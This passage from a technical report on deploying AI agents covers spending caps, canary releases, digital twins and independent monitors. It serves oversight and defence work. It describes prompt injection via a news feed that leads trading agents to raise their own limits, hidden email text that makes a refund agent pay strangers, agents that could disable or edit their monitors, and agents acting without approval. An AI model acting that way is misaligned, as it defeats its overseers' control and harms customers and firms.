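None of these collections can show how often agents fail, because nobody reports the runs that go well, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The collections also overlap, so their totals can't be added together. They are more useful for showing which caps were missing. In Wang and colleagues' 72 harmful cases, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), where an agent took a serious step that a person could have taken only with approval or within tighter limits. Caps on scope and reversibility address both causes. Caps on spending address fewer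 cases, but the losses in those cases can be large. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate bills of $47,000 from agents stuck in loops.

Better models reduce the problem but have not removed it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline tests, most paired with a version that was identical except that it had no hazard. Five models repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. In the tests of unchecked authority, they repeated the harm in 29 to 44 percent of sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 percent of sessions on the 63 tests it completed.

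### What caps cost and how to set them

A cap can block legitimate orders on a busy day as well as orders caused by a fault. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the loss the company would tolerate let through all the routine orders before a price alert, but only 14 percent of the orders in the rush that followed. The rush used up so much of the budget that the agents could place few ordinary orders until the next period. Doubling the budget let through more of the rush orders, but losses then exceeded the company's tolerance in a third of the runs.

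An operator can use past volumes to work out how high a cap must be to let normal work through. Suppose each of ten refund agents issues a roughly normally distributed number of refunds a day, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. A cap of 63 per agent is then high enough on 99 percent of days. Ten such caps add up to 630 refunds, but if the agents' workloads vary independently, their combined total stays below 474 on 99 percent of days. The operator could set caps of 63 per agent and 474 for all ten, and expect the overall cap to block some legitimate refunds on three or four days a year.

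The company's tolerance for loss sets the upper limit. At $200 per refund, 474 refunds could cost $94,800 a day. If the company can bear to lose only $50,000 a day, it shouldn't accept the higher figure just because it is based on past volumes. It could lower the maximum automatic refund to $100, which would limit the daily loss to $47,400, and send larger refunds to a person.

Real volumes are rarely this regular. A product recall could push all ten agents to 63 refunds on the same day, and the overall cap would then block 156 legitimate ones. Replaying at least a year of actual daily totals against the proposed cap, and counting the refunds it would have blocked, is safer than relying on a formula. Staff should also check that the highest past totals weren't caused by faults. For predictable sales and holidays, the company can set a higher cap in advance, with an end date.

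Someone has to approve the remaining surges as exceptions. Mohammadi tested letting an official approve up to 50 extra orders per period, charged to a separate account to keep the extra risk visible. This let through 93 percent of the orders after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure. When one workflow misbehaved, giving each workflow its own budget raised the share of another's orders that went through from 48 to 89 percent.

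Exceptions weaken a cap if people grant them by habit, as can happen with pre-trade warnings at banks and dose limits in infusion pumps. Zhong and colleagues found that users switched off the restrictions on coding tools because the tools kept asking to run commands outside their restricted area. Exceptions therefore need their own cap, and if they occur every day, the operator should recalculate the main cap from recent volumes.

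## Canary deployment: releasing to a few cases first

A cap applies to every run, even when an agent has worked well for a long time. Many faults arise when someone changes a system, as happened at Knight Capital. Canary deployment adds protection then by limiting how many cases the new version handles.

### The stages of a release

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and a team has rewritten its prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends several steps before the new version handles real cases, including tests in a simulator, replay on a digital twin and then shadow mode.

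In shadow mode, the new version's refunds go only to a log while the old version makes the real payments. Hospitals call this a silent trial. It can reveal faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to agents that control robots. Shadow mode caught an average of 17 departures from policy per repetition of the experiment that the isolated tests had missed. It also caught 8 cases of unstable retrying, which the isolated tests never revealed because it depends on live timing.

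Shadow mode tests the later steps of a run less well. If the new version would have asked a customer for a photo, but the old one paid without asking for one, nobody learns what the customer would have sent.

The next step is a canary deployment, in which the new version handles a small share of cases. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting with 1 to 5 percent, while AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* suggests 5 to 10 percent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also describes limiting the new version's permissions and workload. It describes a plain split of cases as adequate for an agent that only summarises documents, but suggests shadow mode or human approval for one that changes records. A refund agent changes records, so a person might approve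 its first few hundred refunds. EU rules similarly require trading firms to introduce new algorithms in a controlled way.

To compare the two versions fairly, the team assigns customers at random to the new version or to an equally large control group on the old one. Comparing this week's results with last week's would confuse the effect of the new prompt with that of, say, a sale. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out two problems that random assignment doesn't remove: the incoming cases may be changing during the comparison, and a retrained model may have learned from the same bad data that prompted the update.

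The customer-support team monitors satisfaction, errors and how often the agent hands a case to a person. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds data leaks and unusual patterns of tool calls as reasons to roll back. None of these measures reliably reveals an overpayment, and the customer may be pleased with it, so someone has to check a sample of refunds against the orders.

If the results are good, the team widens the release in steps, perhaps to 25 percent and then to everyone. If not, it rolls back, returning all cases to an earlier version. AWS recommends automating the rollback so that it takes less than five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter. It also recommends choosing the version to return to in advance, because the previous version may be only an hour old and just as faulty. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for a written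 stop condition and a named authority to apply it, which Knight lacked.

Rollback may fail. In the robot experiments, it succeeded in about 78 percent of attempts when the sensors were noisy. Even when it works, refunds already sent need compensating actions, and customers can still get old answers from a cache, which stores recent answers for reuse. Future AGI's *Agent Rollout Strategies in 2026*, a vendor's guide, describes a scenario in which customers keep getting a bad answer from the cache for 40 minutes after the rollback.

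### What counts as a new version

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies in what defines a release. Changing any of them can alter what the agent does, so each change needs its own canary. AWS warns against assuming that a prompt edit is low-risk just because no code has changed. An agent that rewrites its own instructions during a canary has become a new version, and the earlier clean runs are little evidence of how it will behave.

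An agent may change without the team knowing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that model providers release new versions and that the documents an agent consults change over time. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, all 10,000 daily requests move to the new version at once, with no canary and perhaps no earlier version to roll back to. Where the provider allows it, the operator should pin the agent to a dated version and choose when to move to the next one. Otherwise, the operator can run the same few hundred test cases every day and treat a clear change in the answers as a new release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends logging the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy with every run, so that staff can trace a fault to the change that caused it.

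In a pipeline, a change to one agent also changes the input of the next. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* warns of failures in agents that had an unrecorded dependency on another agent's output. The canary should therefore measure the pipeline's final result as well as the changed agent's output.

### How many runs a canary needs

If a fault affects a share p of runs, and runs are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n runs is:

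P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A 5 percent canary of the refund agent covers 500 runs a day.

| Fault rate | Chance that 500 runs miss it | Clean runs needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Time at 500 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 | 60 days |

The third column follows from setting the chance of a miss, (1 − p)^n, to 5 percent. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the team can rule out a fault rate above about 1 in 1,000, in the sense that a version with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of 3,000 clean runs.

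*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends watching a prompt change for 24 to 48 hours on 5 to 10 percent of traffic. For the refund agent, that means 500 to 2,000 runs. Even 2,000 runs without a fault would not rule out a fault rate of 1 in 670, which would mean 15 bad refunds a day at full traffic.

The formula also holds only if someone recognises the fault when it occurs. If checks catch only a third of wrong refunds, the team needs 9,000 clean runs, or 18 days, to rule out the same rate of 1 in 1,000. Repeating the canary weakens the evidence further. If a version that fails in 1 of 1,000 runs goes through ten 3,000-run canaries, perhaps after minor edits that fix nothing, the chance that at least one comes out clean is about 40 percent.

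A longer canary allows some harm, though much less than a full release. Over six days, a fault that causes a bad refund in 1 of 1,000 runs produces about 3 bad refunds in a canary with 500 runs a day, compared with about 60 in a full release with 10,000 runs a day.

Comparing two ordinary error rates also takes time. If customers complain about 2 percent of refunds under the old version and 3 percent under the new one, a standard test needs about 3,800 runs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which takes nearly eight days.

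### Why repeated checking misleads

Few teams wait eight days to look at the results, nor should they, because a bad version would harm customers in the meantime. But ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look. If two versions are identical, a test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. If the team runs the test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, the rate rises to about 19 percent, because each look is another chance of a false positive.

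Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. In a simple one, the new version and a control group running the old version handle equal numbers of cases. The team starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4/3 for each error from the new version and by 2/3 for each error from the old one, and rolls back if the score reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, each error is equally likely to come from either, so the average multiplier is 1 and the score has no tendency to grow. It then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks.

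If all the errors come from the new version, the score passes 20 at the eleventh error. If the new version makes twice as many errors as the old one, the score takes about 55 errors on average to pass 20. With an old error rate of 1 percent and 500 runs a day in each group, that many errors would take about four days to occur.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a more general test for counts of events such as errors and successful sign-ins. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) extends the approach to whole distributions, such as response times, and gives an upper limit on the number of samples, without which a test of two nearly identical versions might never end. Netflix has used sequential tests in its software releases, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference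 in Randomized Experiments* (2022), which also shortens the tests by adjusting for differences that earlier data can predict. A sequential test can be checked at any time, but it usually needs more runs than a test checked only once to detect a small difference.

### Faults that a canary misses

No canary of reasonable length can rule out a very rare fault. A team that can't accept one disastrous refund in 10,000 would need 60 days of clean runs. A cap on the value of each refund would protect the team sooner.

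Delayed harm is harder to allow for, because complaints may arrive long after the errors that caused them. Suppose a wrong refund is discovered after 20 days on average, with exponentially distributed delays. By the end of a six-day canary, only about 14 percent of the wrong refunds would have been discovered, so 3,000 runs with no reported errors rule out only wrong-refund rates above about 1 in 140. The team could pause the rollout and wait, or expand it while keeping a small control group on the old version for another month or two.

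A canary can also miss faults that affect only rare kinds of cases. In Future AGI's scenario, a new prompt breaks one kind of refund request that the team's 30 test cases didn't cover. The average quality score stays at 0.91 while the score for the affected requests falls to 0.62. If 1 percent of requests are of that kind, six days of the canary include only about 30 of them, and even if all 30 succeed, the failure rate could still be one in ten. A canary limited to volunteers or small customers may also include too few of some kinds of cases. A team can send the new version more of the rare or high-stakes cases, with a person approving each action, and report their results separately.

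Sharing memory between the old and new versions undermines both the limit on harm and the comparison. If the new version writes a false refund rule into a memory that the old version also reads, the error can reach all 10,000 daily requests. Both groups then get worse, so the comparison may show no difference. Rolling back the prompt leaves the false rule in place. The new version needs its own memory, or at least a label on everything it writes, so that staff can find and remove those entries.

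Running two versions at once also creates risks, as it did on Knight's servers. A team should test the two versions running together, including what happens when one takes over work the other left unfinished.

Other faults appear only at full scale. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, a canary of ten would have looked safe, because the company's losses became intolerable only with more agents. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) replays recorded sessions at increasing load to find a system's capacity, but recorded sessions can't show how hundreds of agents would react to one another's purchases. To manage those reactions, the operator needs a simulation and a cap on the combined total.

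### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty Falcon update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers.

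In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way for its Falcon software to detect attacks that misuse communication between programs. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike sent the detection rules separately, in small files it could release at any time. The tests and the first rules used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the twenty-first field, so the software never tried to read that field. On 19 July, a new rule specified a value for it. A checking program passed the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. Falcon then tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

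Several earlier rules had worked without trouble, but their success was no evidence that a rule using a new field would work. CrowdStrike had not released these files in stages. It describes them as configuration data rather than code, and a team might think of a prompt edit the same way.

This fault was ideal for a canary to catch because it struck at the next message between programs. That made p close to 1, so even ten test machines would almost certainly have revealed it within minutes. With a first group of 0.1 percent, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The monitoring would have had to count machines that stopped reporting as failures, though, because a crashed computer can't send an error report.

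CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this fast rollback wasn't enough. Many crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

CrowdStrike now tests every new rule and releases it to successively larger groups, which it calls rings. It collects data after each release before moving to the next ring. Customers can also choose when and where to accept these updates. CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, so a similar mistake should no longer crash the computer.

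### When waiting is the greater risk

CrowdStrike's rules counter new attacks, so each hour of staging leaves some customers without the latest protection. The same conflict arose on a larger scale in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. On 21 October, the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced emergency fixes and told everyone running PHP to update immediately.

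Caution had already caused a long delay in fixing one of the flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces its history back to a 2024 audit. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly because the developers feared choosing the wrong one and knew of no way to exploit the flaw. The fix became urgent in August 2026, when the security company Calif reported both flaws after AI-assisted reviews. Rumours then spread, and Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, so the PHP Foundation brought its announcement forward by a day.

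Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw before the fix was released. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon, which found an attempt against one of its decoy servers on 17 October and others in the hours before the release. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

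A rough calculation shows when staging is worth the delay. Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 servers, and a security fix has a 1 percent chance of taking them all down. Releasing it everywhere at once causes 100 outages on average. Staging avoids nearly all of these but leaves the average server unpatched for two more days. If a takeover by an attacker does 50 times as much harm as an outage, the two risks are equal when attackers take over 1 in 10,000 unpatched servers a day. Above that rate, the company should release the fix everywhere at once.

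A one-hour canary would still catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, and it adds so little exposure that it is worth running unless attackers take over more than about 1 in 200 exposed servers a day. Even in an emergency, a short canary is usually better than none. It should last long enough to reveal the most expensive faults, and the company can look for subtler ones after the release.

By 22 October, the hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network. At the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks had largely been averted. The attacks may also have been harder than people feared. Tsai relays one explanation, that the technique works on a quiet test server but often fails on a busy one, where other requests disturb its timing. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. But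 on 25 October, researchers found signs of a campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. A day of staging would probably have done most hosts little harm, though none could have known this on the day of the release.

The first fix was also incomplete, and PHP had to correct it in November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). This is weak evidence against releasing the fix quickly, because the developers had worked on it for ten weeks and a canary would probably have missed the gap. A canary shows whether a fix breaks normal work, but it tests whether the fix keeps attackers out only if someone attacks the new version during the test.

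Operators can also reduce exposure to a flaw while they test a fix. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, but an agent's operator often has a milder option. If someone finds that hidden text in an email can make the refund agent pay a stranger, the operator can require human approval for every refund while a corrected version goes through canary deployment. The approval rule should stay in place if the correction fails, because rolling back to the old version would restore the flaw.

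## Digital twins: rehearsing changes on a copy

A digital twin lets engineers try a change on a simulated copy before running a canary, which finds faults by exposing some real customers, servers or patients to them. If the change is bad, the damage stays in the copy.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a twin as giving an agent a picture of the system's current state and functions for acting on it. Data from the real system keeps the picture current. SiliconANGLE's *Digital twins give cyber defenders predictive edge* (2025) uses this continual updating to distinguish a twin from a static simulation. Many people use the term more loosely, for any of the following.

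| | What it contains | Follows the live system? | Can it respond to a new action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | A separate installation, often with old or invented data | No | Yes, as far as the installed software goes |
| Static simulator | Equations or rules for a typical system | No | Yes, from its model |
| Log | A record of past events | Yes, after the fact | No |
| Digital twin | Current data from one real system, with a model or copy of how it works | Yes | Yes, from its model or copy |

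### How replay gating works

OWASP's checklist recommends running a replay in a clone before an operator widens an agent's permissions. Under this advice, a company would run the replay before raising its refund agent's limit from $200 to $500 per refund.

1. Engineers restore last Monday's orders and accounts into an isolated clone. They replace the payment service with a dummy, so no money can leave.
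2. They rerun everything the agent did or tried to do that week. Refunds between $200 and $500, which the old limit refused, now go through in the clone.
3. They add up the money for each day and list every account and system that changed.
4. They compare the result with a limit they set beforehand, such as $60,000 a day and no changes outside the refund system. If the worst day comes to $48,000, the agent gets its new limit. If it comes to $75,000, the old one stays.

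They need to set the limit before the replay, because staff who have seen a result of $75,000 may decide that $80,000 is acceptable.

A twin can also check a single action just before it happens. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes such a gate for agents that operate a power grid. The software first checks that the command is on a short list of allowed types and has valid values. It then applies the command to a read-only snapshot of the grid and calculates where the power would flow:

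release action a only if a is a valid command and f(x, a) is in S

Here x is the current state of the grid, f(x, a) is the twin's prediction of the state after the action, and S is the set of states that satisfy every limit. The grid must stay connected, no line may carry more than its rating, generators must stay within their range, and the action may cut off only a limited amount of demand. If the predicted state breaks any limit, the command is blocked and an operator receives a list of the limits it would have broken. On a small test grid, the check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds.

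### When a new agent departs from the log

Engineers can test new permissions or a changed system by rerunning an agent's old actions. To test a changed agent, they have to give it the old inputs and let it choose its own actions. If an agent that manages web servers then chooses a different action, the log can't show how the servers would have responded, because it records only their responses to the old agent.

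| Step | What the log contains | What happens in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server A is short of memory, and the old agent restarts it. | The new agent gets the same alert but moves A's traffic to server B. |
| 2 | Server A comes back and the alert clears. | The log has no reading of B under double load, so the replay returns "alert cleared". |
| 3 | The old agent closes the incident. | The new agent closes it too, and the replay counts a success. |

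In reality, server B might have crashed at step 2. To find out, the engineers need a model of B under double load, or a copy of B with artificial traffic. Once the new agent's actions differ from those in the log, the test is only as accurate as that model or copy.

Long runs make the problem worse. If the new agent makes the same choice as the old one at 90 percent of steps, only 43 percent of eight-step runs follow the log to the end. If a model supplies the replies after a run leaves the log, and each reply has a 95 percent chance of being realistic, ten replies are all realistic in only 60 percent of runs. Engineers should report the runs that stayed on the log separately from those that relied on modelled replies. They still need the second group, because a new agent causes new faults mainly where it acts differently from the old one.

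Human replies are especially hard to model. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an agent that questions callers and routes them to the right team. The agent's developers used a language model to play simulated customers based on transcripts of past calls. These simulated customers can answer questions the real callers were never asked, but their answers are guesses at what the callers would have said. Expert staff also talked to the agent, which gives some protection against bad guesses.

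A model fitted to logs can even get the effect of an action backwards. People with diabetes often take insulin when their blood glucose is already high or rising, so a model trained only on their records may predict that insulin raises glucose. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained neural networks on the records of 25 patients as candidate twins. Repeating the last glucose reading gave a more accurate forecast one and two hours ahead than any of the networks did. But that forecast can't be used to test a dose, because it would be the same whatever the dose.

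Ibrahim and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which they increased the insulin step by step and checked whether the predicted glucose fell. It fell in networks that they had penalised during training for responses in the wrong direction, but rose in networks of the same design trained without the penalty. Engineers can run a similar check on other twins. If they double the traffic to a simulated server and its response time doesn't change, they can't use the twin to predict whether server B would survive.

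### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

Medicine has an unusually well-tested example in the type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in place of animal trials for certain insulin treatments, including algorithms that read a glucose sensor and adjust an insulin pump. A fault in such an algorithm could kill a patient. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that this was the first computer model the FDA accepted as a substitute for animal trials.

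The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Thirteen equations describe how glucose, insulin and a related hormone behave in each body, with different parameter values for each patient. *Diabetes Technology*, a review, reports that simulating a full day of treatment takes under two seconds. Strictly speaking, this is a static simulator, because the virtual patients receive no data from real ones.

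The developers fitted the 2008 version of the simulator to data from 204 people without diabetes and then adjusted it. When trials began, patients had low blood sugar much more often than the simulator had predicted, so the developers revised it in 2013. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) compared both versions with 96 glucose traces recorded after meals in 24 patients.

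| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable match when blood sugar was low | | 40.7% | 86.4% |
| Clinically acceptable match when it was normal or high | | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Episodes of low blood sugar | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low blood sugar | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

The 2008 version was nearly perfect except when blood sugar was low, which is the most dangerous state. Only about 6 percent of the patients' readings were low, so an average over all readings would have been roughly 96 percent and hidden the fault. Anyone who validates a twin should report its accuracy in rare, dangerous states separately. The 2013 version overstated the time patients spent with low blood sugar, which is safer than understating it.

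Visentin's comparison was also lenient, because it matched each real trace with whichever of the 100 virtual adults fitted best. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and the breakfast of the same person. The FDA had accepted both versions for single meals only. A 2017 version added changes in the body's response to insulin over the day. Learning about those changes required a hospital study in which 20 patients stayed for three days and gave 15 blood samples around one meal a day.

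*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator leaves out physical activity, which affects blood glucose. The simulator's equations also model the body but not the patient's decisions, such as when to check a reading or take a dose. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a separate model of those decisions, which another group of researchers built and connected to the simulator. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in patients, and recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. The simulator replaced animal trials, but new algorithms still had to go through human trials.

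Researchers at the University of Virginia have since given individual patients their own digital twins. In a six-month trial, 72 participants could test new settings for their insulin system on their twin. Their time in the target glucose range rose from 72 to 77 percent, according to UVA School of Medicine's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026). Keeping the twin's glucose data current is fairly easy, because sensors supply a reading every five minutes. Meals and exercise are harder to track, since somebody usually has to record them.

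### Power grids and computer networks

Rafy tested TwinGridShield with a random command generator instead of a language model. In 500 simulated attack trials, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions and the gate released none of them. This result shows only that the software applies its own rules, because Rafy used the same grid model as the gate to decide which actions were unsafe.

Rafy then tested the gate with an inaccurate twin. When the real demand at each point differed from the twin's figure by up to 20 percent, the gate released 5.6 percent of the unsafe actions. When the real lines could carry 20 percent less than their ratings in the twin, it released 30 percent. An operator who doubts the recorded ratings can enter lower ones, but this will also block some safe actions.

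Retries can turn a small error rate into a large one. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes industrial control agents that test a plan on a simulator and are prompted to try again if it fails. This helps an agent correct mistakes, but it also creates more chances for an unsafe plan to pass because of a gap in the twin. If each unsafe attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of passing, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will pass, so the number of retries needs a cap.

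*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a system that caps each task at five steps by default. Approvals expire after five minutes, which limits how far the grid can change between the test and the action. The paper reports tests of four language models on a twin of the Greek transmission grid. These tests measure how well the models use the twin, but provide little evidence of how closely the twin matches the grid. The twin calculates only steady states, so it can't show what happens in the first seconds after a switch opens.

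A twin offers little protection if it relies on the same bad data as the agent. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that, in a simulated local grid, a twin-based gate approved 95 percent of unsafe requests when it used the same corrupted data as the agent, compared with 3.1 percent when it also used independent meter readings. Ordinary mistakes in the records can mislead a twin too. Xia's examples include a solar installation recorded on the wrong phase and a stretch of line that is now supplied from elsewhere. Standard checks for bad data caught large errors of this kind but missed small ones.

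One way to guard against an inaccurate twin is to make a quarter or half of the change, measure the effect and continue only if it matches the twin's prediction. This serves as a canary test of the twin. It suits changes that an operator can make in parts, such as raising a solar farm's output, but not all-or-nothing changes such as opening a switch.

Xia also gave the gate to agents based on Claude models, which could choose whether to use it. They used it in 93 to 100 percent of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the remaining ones came from the gate's own errors.

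Computer networks are easier to copy than grids, because an emulator can reproduce the behaviour of real devices and protocols instead of approximating it with equations. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, builds every task in an emulator and confirms that a reference solution works before any agent attempts it. This also catches mistakes in the tests, which are written with help from a language model and could otherwise contain the same misunderstanding of a protocol as the agent. An emulated network still lacks real users, ageing cables and the neighbouring networks that other companies run.

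Bilal and colleagues surveyed agents for networks and IT and found fairly strong evidence for agents that diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations. Good results on a twin don't yet fill that gap, because few of them have been compared with the results of the same change on the live system.

### Simulated markets of AI agents

Past prices are a poor test for a trading agent that places large orders, because those orders would have changed the prices. A simulated market can produce a new price after each trade. It can also include the AI agents themselves, whereas the diabetes simulator has to represent a patient with equations. However, agents may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

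The Bank of England is working on such simulations with other countries' authorities, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, says the aim is to learn when AI trading agents might herd, all buying or selling together, and so make a crisis worse. The work could also explore whether giving the agents different objectives would make herding less likely. The letter reports no results, so outsiders can't yet judge how realistic the simulations are.

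The risk of a crash will depend heavily on how similar the agents are. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10 percent chance of selling on a bad day. If they decide independently, about ten sell on average, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one bad day in a thousand. If they all use the same model and react identically, all 100 sell on one bad day in ten. The average number of sales is the same in both cases, so a simulation that matches the average could still miss the crash.

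We can't yet tell from real markets which case is closer to the truth. Breeden writes that financial firms do not seem to have adopted advanced AI in a way that threatens the whole system, though this could change quickly. For now, a simulated market can reveal dangerous combinations of agents, but any crash probability it produces depends on assumptions.

### Keeping the copy accurate

When each calculation takes milliseconds, most of the expense of a twin lies in connecting it to live data, correcting its records and checking its predictions. After each release, engineers should compare the predicted effect with the real one and use the difference to set a safety margin. In Xia's simulated grid, with sound data, the twin's error in predicting the highest voltage had a standard deviation of 0.0008, on a scale where 1 is the normal voltage. A margin of three standard deviations would lower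 the legal-style limit from 1.05 to about 1.0476.

A margin covers random errors, but not a connection missing from the twin. At PocketOS, a twin of the staging environment alone would have made the deletion look harmless, because the agent's token also worked in production and the backups were in the same volume. Engineers can find some of these missing connections by listing every credential and network connection the live agent can use, then checking whether each has a counterpart in the twin.

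A replay of one randomly chosen week has only about a 2 percent chance of including a yearly event, such as the annual accounts or the busiest sales day. Engineers can add those days from older logs and invent states that have never occurred, such as a payment provider failing during a sale. Shadow mode can then supply current inputs that nobody thought to include.

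## Monitors outside the chain of agents

A digital twin that runs on the same bad data as an agent will approve the agent's mistakes. Likewise, a monitor that takes its figures from the live agents it watches will repeat their errors and raise no alarm.

A monitor may be independent of the agent it watches in some respects but not others. The table lists six things that a refund agent and its monitor might share.

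| | The monitor is independent if | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | It reads orders and payments from systems the agent can't write to | The agent misreads a $50 order as $500, and the monitor compares the refund with the misread figure |
| Code | It doesn't use the agent's software for the same step | One currency bug misleads both |
| Credentials | It has its own account, which the agent can't use | An agent that finds the password can switch off the monitor or edit its log |
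| Model | It uses a different model, or none | Both misunderstand the same refund rule |
| Organisation | Another team sets its thresholds | A team with a target for fast refunds loosens the check that slows them |
| Power to halt | It can block an action itself | It sends the agent a warning, and the agent carries on |

Separate inputs can make a large difference, as independent meter readings did in Xia's simulated power grid. OWASP's September 2025 draft on cascading failures gives an invented example in which several security agents share one service account. An attacker who gains access to the account can have genuine alerts marked as false, delete the logs and falsify the compliance figures while the system appears to work normally.

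### OWASP's trading scenario

The same OWASP draft describes a trading firm with separate agents for market analysis, risk, positions and execution. An attacker hides instructions in a news feed, and the analysis agent passes on false information about the market. The risk agent responds by raising the firm's position limits. The position agent then approves larger trades, and the execution agent carries them out. Compliance monitoring finds no violation, because every trade is within the new limits.

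Suppose the limit on holdings of one stock was $10 million, the risk agent raised it to $50 million, and the firm bought $40 million of the stock. The compliance check compared $40 million with $50 million and correctly found no breach of the raised limit. The check failed because the risk agent, one of the agents it monitored, could change the limit it used. A different model, separate credentials and the power to halt would not have helped while the check still used that limit.

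To prevent this, the compliance check can keep its own copy of the limit, which only a named person outside the trading team can raise. The check would then block the purchase for exceeding the limit by $30 million. Legitimate increases would take longer because they would have to wait for that person. To reduce the delay, the firm could let the risk agent lower limits freely and raise them by a small amount, say to $12 million, without asking.

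The check also needs its own record of the firm's holdings, taken from the exchange or the broker that settles the trades. If the check uses a language model, that model should not read the news feed, because the instructions hidden there could mislead it too. Even then, the corrupted analysis could lead the firm to take a bad $10 million position, which no limit check would flag.

The draft recommends "four-eyes approval", in which a second agent must verify critical decisions. The second agent is less useful if it often makes the same mistakes as the first.

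### What a shared cause costs

Suppose two checks each miss 5 percent of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of cases. Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as a wrong figure in a database they share. Reliability engineers estimate the joint miss rate with the beta-factor model:

joint miss rate ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

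If two checks each have a miss rate of p = 0.05, and a share β = 0.2 of those misses has a common cause, the probability that both miss is 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)², or about 1.2 percent. That is more than four times the 0.25 percent expected if the checks were independent, and most of it comes from the first term, the common-cause misses.

| Arrangement | Joint miss rate | Missed per 10,000 bad actions |
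|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 0.25% | 25 |
| Two checks, a fifth of misses shared | 1.16% | 116 |
| Three checks, the same fifth shared by all | 1.01% | 101 |
| Two checks, a tenth of misses shared | 0.70% | 70 |
| Two checks that each miss 2.5%, a fifth shared | 0.54% | 54 |

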